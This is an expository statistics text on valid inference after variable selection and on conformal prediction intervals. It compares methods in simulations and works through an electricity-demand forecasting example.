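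Randomized conditional inference relates to thinning as carving relates to a strict split. The forecaster selects on a noisy copy of the data, then draws inferences from the original data, conditional on that selection. With one coefficient and noise of equal variance, the calculation is identical to carving. According to Neufeld and colleagues, a little noise can shorten conditional intervals drastically. However, the forecaster again needs a separate calculation for every selection rule.

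All the methods that add noise share a drawback with random splitting, because two people who apply the same rule to the same data can select different models.

### Cross-fitting solves a different problem

Cross-fitting also uses every observation for both purposes, but it is designed for a coefficient that the analyst chose before seeing the data and that requires flexible preliminary models to estimate.

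Suppose the question, fixed in advance, is how a price rise affects electricity demand once weather and industrial output are taken into account. The analyst divides the data into two parts. Using the first part, a machine-learning model learns to predict price and demand from the other variables, and the analyst applies it to the second part. The analyst then swaps the parts, so that every month has predictions *p̂<sub>t</sub>* and *ŷ<sub>t</sub>* from a model that never saw it. The estimate is

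$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_t(p_t-\hat p_t)(y_t-\hat y_t)}{\sum_t(p_t-\hat p_t)^2}.$$

The sums run over all the months, so the interval avoids the 41 percent increase in width that comes from halving the sample. Errors in the two preliminary models affect the estimate mainly through their product, so standard intervals are valid in large samples if both errors shrink faster than *n*<sup>−1/4</sup>.

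Averaging the estimates from the two halves doesn't work when the choice of predictor depends on the data. If industrial output is selected in one half and the gas price in the other, there is no single coefficient to average. Reporting a result only when the same predictor is selected in both halves brings the selection bias back. Consider a predictor whose true coefficient is zero but which passes AIC in both halves. If the two estimates have the same sign, their average is always at least two full-record standard errors from zero, so the usual 95 percent interval excludes zero. If the signs differ, the average is almost always close enough to zero for the interval to include it. The two cases are equally likely, so coverage is about 50 percent.

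### Head-to-head comparisons

In their review, D'Alessandro and Thoresen used mixed models, which are regressions for grouped data such as repeated measurements on patients. Their smallest simulation had 20 groups of five observations each, and three of the six candidate predictors mattered. The table gives averages over 500 repetitions for nominal 95 percent intervals.

| Method | Relevant predictors found | Coverage for irrelevant predictors | Average interval length (standard deviation) |
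|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for selection | 93% | 82% | 1.07 (0.09) |
| Strict split | 60% | 94% | 1.59 (0.18) |
| Conditional on selection by a version of AIC | 83% | 93% | 1.51 (0.15) |
| Conditional on selection by the lasso | 73% | 95% | 1.70 (1.17) |
| Conditional on stepwise selection | 74% | 93% | 1.97 (1.93) |
| Lasso intervals for the full model's coefficients | 58% | 97% | 1.69 (0.46) |

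All five corrections brought coverage close to the nominal level or above it. The strict split found far fewer relevant predictors than the AIC-based method, although their intervals had similar average lengths. With 50 groups, the gap narrowed to 95 percent for the strict split against nearly 100 percent for the AIC-based method.

The more elaborate methods worked less well in larger searches. The AIC method became too slow beyond 15 predictors. The conditional lasso method generates new samples and keeps those that lead to the same model. With 25 predictors, it could keep only 13 percent of the samples, compared with 93 percent for stepwise selection, and beyond 50 predictors it had almost no power. The lasso version did better on real cholesterol data to which D'Alessandro and Thoresen had added 200 noise variables. It detected the effect of age in 95 percent of repetitions, compared with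 72 percent for the split, but its intervals were about 2.5 times as long.

*Statistical Inference After Variable Selection in Cox Models* (Schemet and Friedrich-Welz, February 2026) compared methods for Cox regression, which relates predictors to the rate of an event such as death. The simulations used 75 to 800 patients and 10 to 50 predictors, with 1,000 repetitions per setting, and the intervals were meant to have 90 percent coverage. Under a strict split, coverage was close to 90 percent in most settings with about 300 patients or more. Coverage under the exact conditional method was clearly below 90 percent when cross-validation chose the lasso penalty, and this method had the widest intervals.

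They attribute the low coverage to the tuned penalty, which breaks the method's assumptions. Tuning is probably only part of the explanation, since they also rate coverage as below nominal with a fixed penalty in their summary. The theory is exact for normal errors, but its Cox version relies on approximations.

The debiased lasso, which corrects each lasso estimate for the shrinkage caused by the penalty, did best in these simulations, with coverage close to nominal and the shortest intervals. But its intervals are for the coefficients in the full model, while the intervals from the split and the conditional method are for those in the selected model, so the lengths are not strictly comparable. On real breast cancer data, the debiased lasso's intervals were narrow for continuous predictors and very wide for yes-or-no ones.

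Neufeld and colleagues compared methods of inference for a regression tree, which divides the observations into groups with similar outcomes. Their simulations had 200 observations and 20 predictors. A strict split, thinning, conditional inference and randomized conditional inference all reached the nominal 90 percent coverage. Ordinary conditional inference identified the true groups best, but some of its intervals were extremely long when the signal was weak. With a strong signal, its median interval was shorter than with a split or thinning. The split sometimes left no observations for inference in one group, which made the interval infinite. For a given quality of selection, randomized conditional inference had shorter intervals than splitting or thinning.

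These simulations gave the methods the true noise variance, which favours thinning and the conditional methods because a strict split does not need it. In a test on real gene data, whose distribution was uncertain, thinning gave p-values that were somewhat too small for genes that should have shown no difference.

### What carries over to time series

None of these comparisons used data from only one time series, which is all the electricity forecaster has. D'Alessandro and Thoresen's data were dependent within each group but included at least ten independent groups.

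Simultaneous inference has the most general result. Kuchibhotla and colleagues construct confidence regions that are valid in large samples for any selected regression, without assuming normal errors or a correct model. Their approach extends to dependent observations. The regions also take much less computation than Berk and colleagues' constant, which requires a search through every model. However, they are harder to report because they restrict combinations of coefficients instead of giving a simple range for each one.

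Conditional inference and added noise can both handle correlated errors if the forecaster knows the full covariance matrix Σ of the outcomes. Rasines and Young show that the added noise must then have the same correlation structure as the outcomes. If *W* is drawn from a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the covariance between *Y* + *W* and *Y* − *W* is Σ − Σ = 0. If the noise were instead drawn independently for each month in the earlier example with correlated months, the averages of the two records would still have a correlation of about 0.5, the same as after a random split.

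A forecaster rarely knows Σ, and estimating it from 120 months is difficult. The standard theory for these methods also holds the predictors fixed while the outcomes vary, which is a problem for any model that uses each month's demand to predict the next. Adding noise to demand would then either change the predictors or leave the original outcomes visible in them.

Carving requires knowing how the selection block and the full record behave jointly, which Lunde's large-sample result for strict splits does not provide. Cross-fitting is usually adapted to time series by using unbroken blocks of time and leaving a gap around the block being predicted.

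### Intervals for the forecast itself

A forecaster who wants a range for next month's demand does not need a valid interval for any coefficient. Split conformal prediction builds the range directly from past forecast errors:

1. Select and fit a model by any method on one part of the data.
2. Calculate its absolute errors on *m* reserved calibration observations.
3. Find the *k*-th smallest error, where *k* is 0.95(*m* + 1) rounded up.
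4. Report the new forecast plus or minus that error.

If the calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error has the same chance of having any rank among the *m* + 1 errors. It is therefore no larger than the *k*-th smallest calibration error with probability at least *k*/(*m* + 1), which is at least 95 percent. This holds even if the model is wrong and the errors are not normal.

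A finite 95 percent interval needs at least 19 calibration observations. With 19, *k* is 19, and the interval extends from the forecast by the largest absolute error in each direction. With 18, *k* is still 19 but there are only 18 errors, so only an infinite interval can guarantee the coverage. The earlier interval, from the smallest to the largest error, needed 39 observations because it estimated each end separately instead of being symmetric around the forecast.

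Nineteen calibration observations give a valid but unstable 95 percent prediction interval. With normal errors, its half-width falls between 1.45 and 3.00 standard deviations in the middle 90 percent of calibration samples. The 95 percent guarantee holds on average over all calibration samples, but in 13.5 percent of them the interval covers less than 90 percent of new outcomes.

The electricity forecaster could select and fit a model on months 1–96 and calibrate on months 97–120. As with test months, the forecaster must not use the calibration months to choose the model. Refitting the model on all 120 months after calibration also loses the formal guarantee. With ten coefficients, not refitting raises the expected squared error by only about 2 percent.

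Time series generally violate exchangeability. If the standard deviation of the errors rises by half after the calibration period, an interval that covered 95 percent of outcomes will cover only 81 percent. Correlated errors cause a milder problem in a stable series. Average coverage can still be close to 95 percent with a long calibration period, but a short one contains less information than the same number of independent errors would. Misses also tend to come in runs.

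Adaptive conformal methods respond to misses as they occur. Let α<sub>*t*</sub> be the error rate that the forecaster aims for in month *t*, and let miss<sub>*t*</sub> be 1 if the interval misses the outcome and 0 otherwise. The forecaster updates the target by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(0.05-\text{miss}_t),$$

so each miss makes the next interval wider, and each success makes it slightly narrower. Here γ sets the speed of adjustment. Adding up the updates over *T* months gives

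$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\text{miss}_t-0.05=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

If the interval becomes infinite when α<sub>*t*</sub> falls to zero or below, and empty when α<sub>*t*</sub> reaches one, α<sub>*t*</sub> never moves more than γ outside the range from 0 to 1. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches 5 percent for any sequence of outcomes, without assuming exchangeability or stationarity. But the guarantee covers only the average over time, and it takes a long record to become useful. With a starting target of 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the miss rate over *T* forecasts is guaranteed to be within 20/*T* of 5 percent. After 24 months this bound is 0.83, which guarantees almost nothing, and reducing it to one percentage point would take 2,000 forecasts.
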